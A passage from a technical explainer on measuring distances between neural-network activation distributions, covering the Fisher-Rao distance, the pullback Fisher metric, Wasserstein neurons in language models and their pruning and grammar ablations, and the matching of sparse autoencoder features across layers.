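√(½ Σ (ln λᵢ)²),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of *A*⁻¹*B*. They are the factors by which the variance changes along a suitable set of directions. In the one-dimensional case, the only factor is 9, and the formula again gives 1.55. For Gaussians fitted to the two sets of neuron outputs, the factor is 7 and the distance is 1.38.

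When two Gaussians differ only in their means, the Fisher-Rao distance depends only on the Mahalanobis distance, which is the difference of means measured in units of the activations' spread. Nielsen (2023), in *A numerical approximation method for the Fisher-Rao distance between multivariate normal distributions*, computes a Fisher-Rao distance of 2.61 between two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 3. This is less than the Mahalanobis distance of 3 because the shortest path runs through wider Gaussians, where a given shift of the mean is harder to detect and so adds less to the distance. The gap grows with the shift. Pinele, Strapasson and Costa (2020), in *The Fisher–Rao Distance between Multivariate Normal Distributions*, work out a two-dimensional case with a Mahalanobis distance of 8.06 and a Fisher-Rao distance of 5.01. The Fisher-Rao distance always increases with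 the Mahalanobis distance here, so if sets of activations differ only by a shift, both distances rank pairs in the same order.

Nobody has an explicit formula for the distance in more than one dimension when both the mean and the covariance differ, and *Some notes on the Hellinger distance and various Fisher-Rao distances* (2025) lists this as an open problem. A common substitute combines the mean and covariance into a matrix with one extra row and column, then applies the equal-mean formula, which gives a lower bound on the true distance. Nielsen's approximation divides a curve between the two Gaussians into short pieces. For each piece, it sums the KL divergences in both directions between the endpoints and takes the square root, then it adds up the results. This works because the two KL divergences sum to about δᵀ*F*δ for nearby distributions whose parameters differ by δ, so the square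 root is about the length of the step.

The distance also depends on the family of distributions the path may pass through. If the path may pass through any distribution, not only Gaussians, the distance is 2 arccos of the overlap, where the overlap is the sum (or integral) of √(*pq*) over all outcomes. For standard deviations 1 and 3 this gives 1.37 instead of 1.55. This version of the distance can never exceed π, and it needs no Gaussian fit when the distributions are already lists of probabilities, such as a model's next-token predictions.

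#### Rescaling the activations

Multiplying every activation by 10 changes the standard deviations from 1 and 3 to 10 and 30, and the order-2 Wasserstein distance from 2 to 20. The Fisher-Rao distance stays at 1.55 because it depends only on the ratio of the standard deviations. Nielsen gives the general rule that shifting all the activations, or applying any invertible linear map to them, leaves the Fisher-Rao distance between the two Gaussians unchanged. Shifts and rotations also leave the Wasserstein distance unchanged, but stretching does not. If the standard deviations are 101 and 103 instead of 1 and 3, the Wasserstein distance is still 2, while the Fisher-Rao distance falls from 1.55 to 0.03.

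A good argument for wanting this property is that a network can store the same information at any scale. If one layer multiplied a coordinate by 100 and the next layer divided its weight for that coordinate by 100, the model would behave identically, but Euclidean distances between its activations would change. Picozzi (2026) raises this objection in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*. It applies equally to Wasserstein distances, since they add up Euclidean ones. The few very large coordinates that can dominate a Euclidean comparison have no special weight in a Fisher-Rao distance.

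The drawback is that directions in which the activations barely vary count as much as any other. A standard deviation that goes from 0.001 to 0.003 also contributes 1.55, even if differences that small don't affect the rest of the network. So the choice between the two distances depends partly on whether one thinks the scale of the activations is meaningful.

A theorem by Nikolai Chentsov gives a reason to use Fisher information. Suppose we split one outcome of an experiment into two by an unrelated random draw with fixed odds. The new labels carry no extra information, so a sensible distance should not change. Chentsov proved that, for distributions over a finite set of outcomes, Fisher information gives the only geometry with this property, apart from an overall scale. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the distance works best in any particular experiment. Herrera-Esposito and Burge used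 several distances in turn to learn linear features that pushed classes of data as far apart as possible. Features learned with the Fisher-Rao distance gave about the same classification accuracy as those from established methods, but the Hellinger distance, which is computed directly from the overlap between distributions, without a path, gave the best accuracy.

#### Fewer samples than dimensions

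The equal-mean formula requires inverting a covariance matrix. A sample of *n* activations varies in at most *n* − 1 directions, so 100 activations with 4,096 coordinates each have zero fitted variance in at least 3,997 directions, and their covariance matrix has no inverse. Two such samples also vary in different directions, so some of the factors λᵢ are zero or infinite, and the estimated distance is infinite whatever the true distance is. The Gaussian formula for the Wasserstein distance uses no inverse, so it still gives a finite but biased estimate.

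*Manifold-regression to predict from MEG/EEG brain signals without source modeling* (2019) has a short proof that no formula can get round this without giving something up. If one cloud of points lies along the horizontal axis and another along the diagonal, shrinking the vertical axis towards zero leaves the horizontal cloud where it was and brings the diagonal cloud closer and closer to it. A distance that ignores invertible linear maps must keep its original value throughout, but if it is also continuous, it must shrink to zero. Both can hold only if the distance between the two clouds was zero to begin with.

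The usual fix is shrinkage, which mixes the fitted covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix so that every direction has some variance. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) applies it to the activations of image networks, using a standard formula to set the amount of shrinkage from the data. Shrinkage makes the distance finite, but the distance then depends on the original scale of the activations again, and it can depend heavily on the amount of shrinkage. Suppose one set has variance 1 in some direction and the other has variance 0. This direction alone contributes 3.3 to the distance if we add 0.01 to both variances, and 6.5 if we add 0.0001.

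Another option is to ignore the correlations between coordinates, which leaves one variance to estimate per coordinate and makes the squared distance a sum over coordinates. Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022) do this in *IGEOOD*, a detector of unusual inputs. Researchers can also project the activations onto a few directions before fitting anything.

Having more samples than dimensions is not enough for an accurate estimate either. For two samples of 10,000 activations from the same Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, the equal-mean formula gives a distance of about 48, although the true distance is 0. With a million samples each, it still gives about 4. Tripling the standard deviation in one direction is a large change, but it produces a true distance of only 1.55. Nielsen warns about such errors in high dimensions, and *Random matrix-improved estimation of covariance matrix distances* offers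 estimators that correct for them. A same-distribution baseline is at least as necessary here as for Wasserstein distances.

### The pullback Fisher metric

A language model maps each activation to a next-token distribution, so we can define the pullback Fisher metric without fitting a Gaussian. We treat the activation as the parameter θ and the next-token distributions as the family.

Start at the last layer. Every token *i* in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector *wᵢ*, and its logit is the dot product of *wᵢ* with the final activation *x*. After the softmax, the log-probability of token *i* is

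log *pᵢ* = *wᵢ*·*x* − log Σⱼ exp(*wⱼ*·*x*).

The score is the gradient of this with respect to *x*. The first term contributes *wᵢ*, and the second contributes the average unembedding vector, with each token weighted by its probability. Call that average *w̄*. The score of token *i* is therefore *wᵢ* − *w̄*, and the Fisher information is its covariance:

*H* = Σᵢ *pᵢ* (*wᵢ* − *w̄*)(*wᵢ* − *w̄*)ᵀ.

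*H* is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the model's own prediction. If we change the final activation by a small vector Δ, the KL divergence is about ½ Δᵀ*H*Δ, which is half the variance of the resulting changes in the logits. Raising all the logits equally therefore has no effect, because the variance is zero, and changes to the logits of implausible tokens hardly matter, because those tokens have almost no weight.

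#### An example with two tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, with unembedding vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0). When each token has probability 0.5, the average vector is (0, 0), and the variance along the horizontal direction is 1. When the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the average is (0.98, 0), and the variance is 1 − 0.98², or about 0.04. A horizontal step of 0.1 produces a KL divergence of about 0.005 in the first case and 0.0002 in the second.

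The variance along the vertical direction is zero whatever the probabilities are, so moving the activation from (0, 0) to (0, 100) does not change the prediction, even though the Euclidean distance is 100.

*Concept frustration* (2026) proves the general version for a small network with two possible outputs. The metric is *p*(1 − *p*) times *gg*ᵀ, where *g* is the gradient of the difference between the two logits. In the example, *g* is (2, 0), so the metric's only nonzero entry is 0.25 × 4 = 1, as before. With two outputs, at most one direction matters at a given activation, however many coordinates the activation has.

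#### Carrying the metric back to an earlier layer

Most interpretability work happens at earlier layers. Let *h* be an activation there. The layers in between turn it into the final activation *x*, and their Jacobian *J* is the table of how fast each coordinate of *x* changes with each coordinate of *h*. A small change δ in *h* becomes a change of about *J*δ in *x*. Substituting this into ½ Δᵀ*H*Δ gives

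KL ≈ ½ δᵀ*G*δ, with *G* = *J*ᵀ*HJ*.

The matrix *G* is called the pullback Fisher metric because it carries the geometry of the output back to the earlier layer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive *G* in this form in *FishBack*, a method for steering language models.

Now suppose the layers in between swap the two coordinates, tripling the one that becomes horizontal and halving the one that becomes vertical. At the earlier layer, the vertical direction then has a value of 9 at even odds, and the horizontal direction has no effect. So the directions that matter can be completely different from one layer to the next, and they can't be identified from the activations alone.

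*J* treats the layers in between as linear, but this doesn't introduce a second approximation for very small changes. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which carries the metric back to the input token vectors, shows that *G* is the exact second derivative of the KL divergence at zero change. The full expression for that derivative includes the network's curvature, but multiplied by the slope of the KL divergence, which is zero at the starting point.

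*G* also solves the problem of scale, which the Fisher-Rao distance solves only partly. If we stretch the activation coordinates and adjust the next layer to compensate, *J* changes to match, and δᵀ*G*δ stays the same. Directions with tiny variance also no longer get undue weight, because *G* weights directions by their effect on the output. *G* can be computed for a single activation, so we don't need to estimate a covariance from samples.

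### What the pullback metric costs

For an activation with 4,096 coordinates, *G* has 4,096² entries, or about 17 million. At 4 bytes each, they take up 67 MB, which is easy to store for one activation. But each activation has its own *G*, so storing the matrices for 10,000 activations takes 671 GB.

Time is a bigger problem. *J* has 4,096 columns, and finding each one takes a Jacobian-vector product, a calculation of how the final activation responds to a small change in one direction. Wang and colleagues avoid this by never building *J* or *G*. Most uses need only the product of *G* with some vector *v*, and they compute it in three stages:

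- They move the activation slightly along *v* and slightly against it, run the later layers both times, and take the difference. This gives *Jv*.
- They multiply by *H*, using only the 1,000 most likely tokens, which carry nearly all the probability.
- They run one backward pass, the same operation that computes gradients in training, to multiply by *J*ᵀ.

They then approximate *G* using its 50 most important directions. They first multiply *G* by 70 random vectors to find the subspace where *G* is large, then by another 70 vectors that span this subspace to find the directions within it. This takes 140 products, or 280 partial forward passes and 140 partial backward passes per activation. The table compares the computation each method needs at 4,096 coordinates and includes the Fisher-Rao formula for reference.

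| Method | Main work | Memory for 10,000 activations |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher-Rao, equal-mean Gaussians | Two covariances and one set of eigenvalues, once per pair of sets | 134 MB for the two covariances |
| Full *G* | 4,096 Jacobian-vector products per activation | 671 GB |
| *G* reduced to 50 directions | 140 products with *G* per activation | 8 GB |

Wang and colleagues' measurements don't settle whether it is safe to discard 4,046 of 4,096 directions. They computed *G* exactly for GPT-2 Small, an old model with 768 coordinates, and measured the effective rank of *G*, roughly the number of directions that carry most of the total. The median was 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11, so 50 directions would have been too few at layer 11. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have 4,096 coordinates, the median was between 3 and 6. That is reassuringly far below 50, but they computed the rank within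 the 50 retained directions, so it could not have exceeded 50.

Researchers often don't need *G*. If they already know which change they want to test, they can run the model with and without the change and compute the KL divergence directly, which takes two forward passes and no approximation. *G* is useful when they need to search, as in steering, where they want to find which of thousands of directions disturbs the prediction least.

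### Local, approximate and different for every input

The quadratic formula is accurate for small changes. Picozzi compared ½ δᵀ*G*δ with the measured KL divergence in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, covering 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

The metric estimates KL divergence poorly for large changes. In the two-token example, moving from the 99/1 prediction back to 50/50 takes a horizontal step of about 2.3. The metric at the starting point gives a KL divergence of 0.10, but the true value is 0.64. The estimate is too low because it holds the model's sensitivity fixed at its starting value, while the actual sensitivity rises as the prediction becomes less certain. In the opposite direction, the estimate is 2.64 and the true value is 1.61.

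Wang and colleagues derive a radius within which the formula is guaranteed to be a close approximation. In their tests on small synthetic models, the typical step was between 82 and 1,183 times longer than that radius. But the least disruptive direction according to *G* was nearly identical to the true one, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.997. So *G* may be more reliable for choosing a direction than for predicting the size of the effect, although synthetic models are weak evidence about large language models.

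A zero in *G* also doesn't rule out effects from larger changes. The neuron that subtracts 4 from the previous neuron's output and applies ReLU is an example. When its input is 3, it outputs 0, and a small change in the input makes no difference. If nothing else uses that input, *G* is zero. But raising the input to 5 crosses the threshold and turns the neuron on.

The metric can differ between inputs, as the drop from 1 to 0.04 in the two-token example shows. Researchers can average *G* over many inputs to get a single matrix, but a direction that matters a great deal for only a few inputs can then look unimportant.

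Finally, *G* in this form covers only the next token. The model also uses the same activation, through attention, when it predicts later tokens, so a change that doesn't affect the next-token prediction could still alter later text. This matters most for models that write long chains of reasoning, where the model may not use information in an early activation until much later. One could define a similar metric over several future tokens, but the number of possible continuations grows so quickly that computing it would require sampling them.

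## Neurons whose outputs are far from Gaussian

A single neuron is the easiest case for a Wasserstein distance. Its outputs are single numbers, so sorting them gives the exact distance, and sampling error stays small. In *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025) used this to search language models for unusual neurons. Most neurons' outputs are roughly Gaussian, so they scored each neuron by the Wasserstein distance between its outputs and a Gaussian.

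In this section, a neuron's output means the weighted sum before the nonlinear function, which many papers call the pre-activation.

### Scoring the shape

Sawmya and colleagues ran Wikipedia text through Pythia-1.4B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B and recorded the outputs of every neuron in the MLP blocks. For each neuron, they subtracted the mean output, divided by the standard deviation, and computed the order-1 Wasserstein distance between the result and a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.

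They normalised the outputs because neurons differ greatly in range and they wanted to compare only the shapes of the distributions. Without this step, a perfectly Gaussian neuron with a standard deviation of 3 would score 1.6, more than any of the non-Gaussian neurons they were looking for. After normalisation, the score doesn't depend on the mean or variance, so it only measures differences that a comparison of means and variances would miss.

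An ordinary neuron in Llama-2-7B scored 0.050, while one from a small group with irregular outputs scored 0.524. For comparison, a hypothetical neuron that outputs −1 half the time and 1 the other half scores 0.54, and one that outputs 0 on 99% of tokens and either −10 or 10 on the rest scores 0.84. A truly Gaussian neuron scores about 0.01 on 10,000 independent samples by chance. So the ordinary neuron is close to Gaussian, and the irregular one is about as far from Gaussian as the neuron that outputs −1 or 1.

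The paper calls the high-scoring neurons Wasserstein neurons. The ranking has no natural cut-off, and different experiments use the top 1%, 3%, 5% or 10%. The team found such neurons in every MLP block that it examined. They don't have especially large weights. In one layer of Pythia-1.4B, only one neuron was in the top 3% by both Wasserstein distance and average weight size.

The team also tried other measures of shape, such as entropy, and preferred the Wasserstein distance because it best separated the irregular neurons they had already noticed from the rest. That is a sensible way to choose a measure, but the measure's success at finding those neurons is therefore not independent evidence for it.

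### Mapping difficulty

Sawmya and colleagues call these neurons "entangled". The word usually suggests a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, but their definition is about something else, namely giving very different outputs for similar inputs. They measure this with a score called mapping difficulty:

- Take many pairs of inputs to the neuron, and divide the distance between the two inputs in each pair by the largest such distance.
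- Divide the difference between the two outputs by the median difference over all pairs.
- Divide the second number by the first, and average over the pairs.

The output differences are divided by their median because a few pairs have very large differences. Those are the pairs of interest, and dividing by the mean or the maximum would shrink their differences.

In Pythia-1.4B, mapping difficulty and Wasserstein distance were highly correlated across neurons, so the team treats the distance as a measure of entanglement. However, some of this correlation may come from the definitions. If all inputs were equally far apart, mapping difficulty would be the mean output difference divided by the median one, which depends only on the shape of the output distribution. It would be 1.18 for Gaussian outputs and 1.44 for exponentially distributed ones. Distances between real inputs vary, so the score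 does contain information about inputs, but lopsided or heavy-tailed outputs can raise it even if the neuron does nothing special with similar inputs.

### Pruning the irregular neurons

The practical motivation was pruning, which sets many of a model's weights to zero so that it takes less compute to run. SparseGPT, a standard pruning method, uses sample text to choose the weights whose removal changes a layer's outputs least.

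Sawmya and colleagues pruned 3% of the neurons in every MLP layer of Llama-3-8B. Pruning the neurons with the highest Wasserstein distance hurt the model's predictions more than pruning those with the highest mean output, variance or weight size, and far more than pruning random ones. When they removed 95% or more of the high-distance neurons' weights, performance on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks collapsed, which did not happen with random neurons. They did not compare Wasserstein distance with skewness or kurtosis, the usual simple measures of shape.

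Leaving these fragile neurons intact made a pruned Llama-2-7B perform worse. The team measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is (lower is better). With 80% of all weights removed evenly, perplexity was 33.3. It rose to 40.4 when the top 3% of Wasserstein neurons kept all their weights, and to 79.5 when the top 10% did. Keeping the total at 80% when 3% were protected meant pruning the other neurons to 82.5%, which removed an eighth of the weights they had left. The harm from this extra pruning seems to outweigh the benefit of protecting the fragile neurons.

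### Sparse Expansion

Sawmya and colleagues then proposed that a Wasserstein neuron might need different weights for different kinds of input. Their method, Sparse Expansion, sorts a layer's inputs into clusters, usually 16. It makes a copy of the layer for each cluster and prunes each copy with SparseGPT, using only that cluster's inputs and no retraining. When the model runs, each input goes to the copy for its cluster.

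The paper compared Sparse Expansion with ordinary SparseGPT at 90% sparsity, meaning that 90% of the weights are zero. The neuron that scored 0.050 improved by 18%, and the one that scored 0.524 improved by 77%. Improvement is measured as SparseGPT's error divided by Sparse Expansion's, so the first neuron's error fell to about 85% of its SparseGPT value and the second's to about 56%.

Across one layer of Pythia-1.4B, a neuron's Wasserstein distance predicted its improvement better than its variance or the average size of its output did. The same was true in a layer of Llama-2-7B, where variance and average output size had no clear relation to improvement.

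Another result from the Pythia layer is harder to reconcile with the idea that one neuron has several meanings. If each meaning produced its own bump in the output distribution, neurons with more bumps should gain more from separate copies. The team fitted each distribution with between one and sixteen Gaussians, chose the best number by a standard criterion, and found that this number explained at most 0.1% of the variation in improvement. This may be partly due to the criterion, which tends to add extra Gaussians to fit small irregularities when there are many samples.

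They also recomputed both scores within each cluster. Among the 10% of neurons with the highest original Wasserstein distances, 98% had a lower distance after the split, with a median fall of 42%. Mapping difficulty fell in 96% of them, but only by a median of 9%. Splitting the inputs made the outputs look much more Gaussian but did little to change how the neurons responded to similar inputs.

Sparse Expansion has modest benefits for compressing models at moderate sparsity. With half its weights removed, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.58 using Sparse Expansion and 5.71 using SparseGPT, compared with 5.12 for the original model. The method also needs memory for all the copies, and the team says it is probably not practical without further work.

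### Negative outputs and grammar

*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same people, examines what Wasserstein neurons do. Its starting point is that the irregular part of these neurons' distributions often lies among the negative outputs. ReLU would turn all of those into zero, but most current language models use smoother functions, such as GELU and SiLU, which let some negative values through. SiLU turns −1 into −0.27 and −5 into −0.03, for example, so two negative outputs can still have different effects on the next layer. In OPT-1.3B, an older model that does use ReLU, the irregular part was on the positive side.

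In one example, the team drew 1,000 random pairs of tokens for a neuron in Pythia-1.4B and picked the ten pairs whose outputs differed most given how similar their inputs were. Most of these pairs involved grammatical words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten, both outputs were negative, but one was much lower than the other.

#### The ablation and its controls

Kong and colleagues tested whether the negative outputs matter by replacing them with zero in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. Each MLP block in these models computes two sets of weighted sums, passes one set through SiLU, and multiplies the two together. The ablation applied to the set that goes through SiLU, just before that function, in the top 1% of neurons by Wasserstein distance in every layer. It left those neurons' positive outputs and all the weights unchanged.

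Zeroing the negative outputs of just 2% of neurons doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral. In Qwen it took 5%.

But any badly damaged model will make grammatical mistakes, so this doesn't show that the neurons have a specific role in grammar. The team used two controls. The first applied the same change to a random 1% of neurons, in ten separate trials. The second applied it to the neurons with the lowest Wasserstein distances, using enough of them to raise perplexity as much as the main ablation did. That took 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

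They then tested grammar on two benchmarks made of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model scores a point when it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so chance is 50%. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs covering a wide range of grammar. TSE has about 350,000 pairs on three topics: subject–verb agreement, reflexives such as "himself", and words such as "ever" that usually need a negative context.

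The last row for each model averages the accuracy on eight other benchmarks, which cover subjects like science questions and common sense.

| Model | Test | Unchanged | Top 1% by Wasserstein distance | Perplexity-matched | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| | Eight others | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 73.9 |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
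| | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| | Eight others | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| | Eight others | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.8 |

In Llama and Mistral, ablating the Wasserstein neurons brought TSE accuracy close to chance, while the perplexity-matched control slightly improved it. Accuracy on BLiMP fell much less, by about 4 and 5 points. On the other benchmarks, the control did more harm. In Llama, it added about 11 points of error, compared with about 4 for ablating the Wasserstein neurons. This is good evidence that the two ablations damage different abilities, because if they differed only in severity, the same one would do more harm on every benchmark.

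The result is weaker in Qwen3. The Wasserstein ablation still harmed grammar more than the control did, but only slightly, and the two did about equal damage on the other benchmarks (2.0 points against 1.7). The result is clear only in the other two models.

Two further tests in Llama support a link to grammar. Compared with the perplexity-matched control, the ablation made the model worse at predicting words such as determiners and auxiliaries, but not nouns, verbs or adjectives. Early layers mattered most, and ablating only the first four added 20 points of error on TSE's pairs with words like "ever".

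Zeroing an output also shrinks the total size of the layer's activation, which could hurt the model by itself because later layers normalise by that size. To check this, the team flipped the sign of the negative values after SiLU and kept their size. Doing this to the top 2% of neurons in each layer raised perplexity from 6.5 to 2,277. The sign therefore carries information, but removing these neurons' positive outputs hurt the model more than removing their negative ones.

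#### When the neurons appear in training

The Pythia models come with checkpoints saved throughout training, and Sawmya and colleagues examined 17 of them for Pythia-1.4B. All the neurons started out roughly Gaussian, as expected with random weights. Those that ended up in the top 3% had separated from the others within 5,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, and then levelled off. Kong and colleagues saw the same pattern in Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, mostly within 50 billion tokens.

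The models' accuracy on TSE rose as these neurons' Wasserstein distances rose. Many things improve early in training, so this correlation alone is weak evidence. A better test was to zero the negative outputs of the same group of neurons, the top 5% in Pythia-1.4B, at each saved stage of training. The damage to grammar grew with the group's average distance, while the damage from the two controls had little relation to it.

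### Many meanings, or skew and heavy tails?

None of this establishes that distance from a Gaussian measures entangled meanings, and it may instead indicate that a neuron detects a single thing. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared five existing GPT-2 models trained from different random initialisations, looking for neurons that respond to the same inputs in all of them. Between 1% and 5% of neurons did. Their outputs had high skewness (a lopsided distribution) and high kurtosis (heavy tails). They were usually negative and occasionally very positive, as one would expect of a neuron that detects a single, rare thing. The remaining neurons had a skewness of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, the same as a Gaussian.

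A sum of many small, unrelated contributions tends towards a Gaussian, so a neuron that mixes many of them should look more Gaussian than a specialised one. Other researchers also use kurtosis to measure specialisation. *CRANE* (2026) uses it to look for neurons that specialise in one language, by comparing how concentrated each neuron's relevance is across languages. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) applies it to a neuron's effects on the logits, where a high value means the neuron strongly affects only a few tokens.

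The Wasserstein score can't distinguish between the two readings, because it rises with any departure from a Gaussian. The invented neuron that outputs −1 or 1 equally often has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value, while the one that outputs 0 on 99% of tokens has a kurtosis of 100. Neither has any skew. Their scores are 0.54 and 0.84, so both would count as Wasserstein neurons.

Kong and colleagues checked whether their score was just measuring skewness or kurtosis. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they listed the top 1% of neurons by each measure and compared the lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The table gives the median Jaccard index over the 32 layers and the corresponding share of neurons that the two lists have in common.

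| Lists compared | Jaccard index | Neurons in common |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance and mapping difficulty | 0.76 | 86% |
| Wasserstein distance and skewness | 0.47 | 64% |
| Wasserstein distance and kurtosis | 0.20 | 34% |

The Wasserstein distance agrees best with mapping difficulty and is not a stand-in for kurtosis. But nearly two thirds of the Wasserstein neurons are also among the most skewed, which is a large overlap for lists that contain only 1% of the layer. The team repeated the grammar ablation on neurons chosen by mapping difficulty and got the same result, as expected, since 86% of the neurons are the same. Ablating the most skewed neurons would be more useful. If that did the same damage to grammar, the Wasserstein distance would add little to skewness, which takes one line of code to compute.

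The roles of individual neurons also suggest specialisation. In Pythia-1.4B, Kong and colleagues found one Wasserstein neuron that separates "and" from other tokens, another that separates punctuation, and another that picks out numbers. These roles look narrow, and the team distinguishes this kind of entanglement from the usual kind, in which unrelated features share a neuron. It seems best to use the score to find unusual and important neurons, and other methods to determine what each one means.

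### Splitting a neuron's outputs by class

A more direct way to look for several meanings is to group a neuron's outputs by the kind of input that produced them. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, using texts labelled by topic, emotion or sentiment. Their "neurons" are single coordinates of a layer's hidden state, rather than the MLP neurons discussed above. They compared the distributions of each coordinate's values on different classes of text.

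Within a class, the values looked roughly Gaussian. In the coordinates that responded most strongly to a class, the distributions for different classes had different centres and overlapped little. If MLP neurons worked like this too, a strongly irregular distribution could be several Gaussians with different centres, one per meaning, but the Gaussian-counting test did not support this explanation.

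The tests of whether each class is Gaussian are fairly lenient, though. The reported skewness is an average over all neurons, so neurons skewed to the left cancel out neurons skewed to the right. In the main test, a distribution counts as "practically normal" if the fraction of values below every point is within 0.1 of the Gaussian's. A uniform distribution differs by at most 0.06, so it would pass. Average kurtosis was between 3.2 and 4.0, which suggests somewhat heavier tails than a Gaussian.

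This hardly matters for the method of Haider and colleagues, which uses only the mean and standard deviation of each class and needs no distance between distributions. They treat values within some number of standard deviations of the mean as belonging to that class. To erase a concept, they change a coordinate only when its value falls in the concept's range. Compared with masking the whole coordinate, this reduced the damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points, and by up to 14 in Llama-3.2-3B.

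In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) compare classes in image classifiers. For each link between two neurons, they multiply the incoming activation by the weight and record whether the product is "significant". This gives every link a probability of being significant for each class of image. They then compute the KL divergence between two classes' probabilities, link by link.

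Their main test was whether the measure could distinguish real learning from memorisation. A classifier trained on images with shuffled labels can memorise the training set without learning anything general. For the image classifier InceptionV3, the average divergence between classes was 0.008 before training, 0.012 after training on shuffled labels, and 0.365 after normal training. The divergence also rose with normal training in two other networks. For the normally trained InceptionV3, it fell to 0.064 on stylised versions of the images, such as cartoons.

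The printed rule for significance is odd, however. It counts a link as significant if the absolute value of its product exceeds the number of inputs times the sum of all the products feeding the same neuron. If the sum is negative, every link passes. If it is positive, a product would usually need to be hundreds or thousands of times the sum, so almost none pass. The measure then mostly records how often each neuron's summed input is negative for a given class. This would explain why exactly half of the links in an untrained vision transformer were significant on every image. The measure may still be useful as a very coarse summary of each neuron's distribution that keeps only the sign of the summed input.

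Khaitan and Banerjee also applied the energy distance to the activations themselves and report that it failed. In InceptionV3, the separation between classes was 13.6 before training, 29.6 after training on shuffled labels and 15.7 after training on normal ones, so the memorising network looked the most organised. In ResNet50 and the vision transformer, normal training reduced the separation. But their figure is the average distance between points in different classes, and they did not subtract the spread within classes, as the energy distance requires. Subtracting it, using their reported averages, gives 0.46, 0.63 and 0.37 for InceptionV3, so the energy distance does fail there, with the memorising network still the most separated. But normal training now increases the separation in ResNet50, from 0.78 to 0.85, and in the vision transformer, from 5.4 to 12.4.

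## Matching sparse autoencoder features by where they activate

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to study individually. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder, which describes a layer's activations with a larger set of features that tend to be easier to interpret. Each autoencoder learns its own set, so finding out whether a feature in layer 12 has a counterpart in layer 13 takes extra work. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, look for counterparts by comparing the distributions of the activations on which each feature is active.

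### How a sparse autoencoder works

For each feature, a sparse autoencoder's encoder computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, adds a constant, and applies a function that sets most of the results to zero. TopK keeps only the *k* largest results, while JumpReLU sets to zero any result below a threshold learned for that feature. The output of this function is the feature's strength on that token. The decoder has one vector per feature, with as many coordinates as the activation. It multiplies each vector by the feature's strength, then adds the products and a constant vector to rebuild the activation.

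Suppose three features have decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3 times the first vector plus 4 times the second, and also 5 times the third. Training favours using few active features, so the autoencoder should learn to use only the third. The autoencoder usually rebuilds an activation only approximately, and the result may not resemble the activations the model itself produces.

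### Matching by decoder vectors

Researchers usually identify a feature by its decoder vector and pair features whose decoder vectors are close. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that picking the nearest vector by cosine similarity gave almost the same pairs as the best one-to-one assignment, with a Jaccard index of 0.978.

Many features have no counterpart for a matching method to find, even when two autoencoders are trained on the same layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. On Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features had a partner with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in both encoder and decoder weights.

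Comparing features from different layers also requires adjusting for scale, because activations grow longer as they pass through the model. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, did this in Gemma 2 by multiplying each decoder vector by its feature's JumpReLU threshold and dividing the encoder weights by the same number. This leaves the autoencoder's output unchanged but makes the length of each decoder vector reflect the scale of its layer. They then paired features one-to-one to minimize the squared distance between weights, and asked a language model whether descriptions of the paired features had the same meaning. The rescaling improved the matches, but in the early layers almost no pairs had the same meaning.

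Scale isn't the only difficulty. Each autoencoder learns decoder vectors that reconstruct its own layer's activations, and the model may represent the same concept along different directions in different layers. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity between decoder vectors can't detect that such features represent the same concept.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that the similarity of two features' decoder vectors puts no limit on how similar their activity is, even within one layer. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for even numbers and another for odd numbers, with identical decoder vectors. Their cosine similarity is 1, but they are never active on the same token. Conversely, two features with perpendicular decoder vectors can be active on exactly the same tokens, at the same strength.

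There is also evidence of this in a real network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested whether the effects of removing a feature carry over to its match in another autoencoder. At layer 6 of the vision model DINOv2, 208 of 512 strong decoder matches failed this test.

### From contexts to a distance

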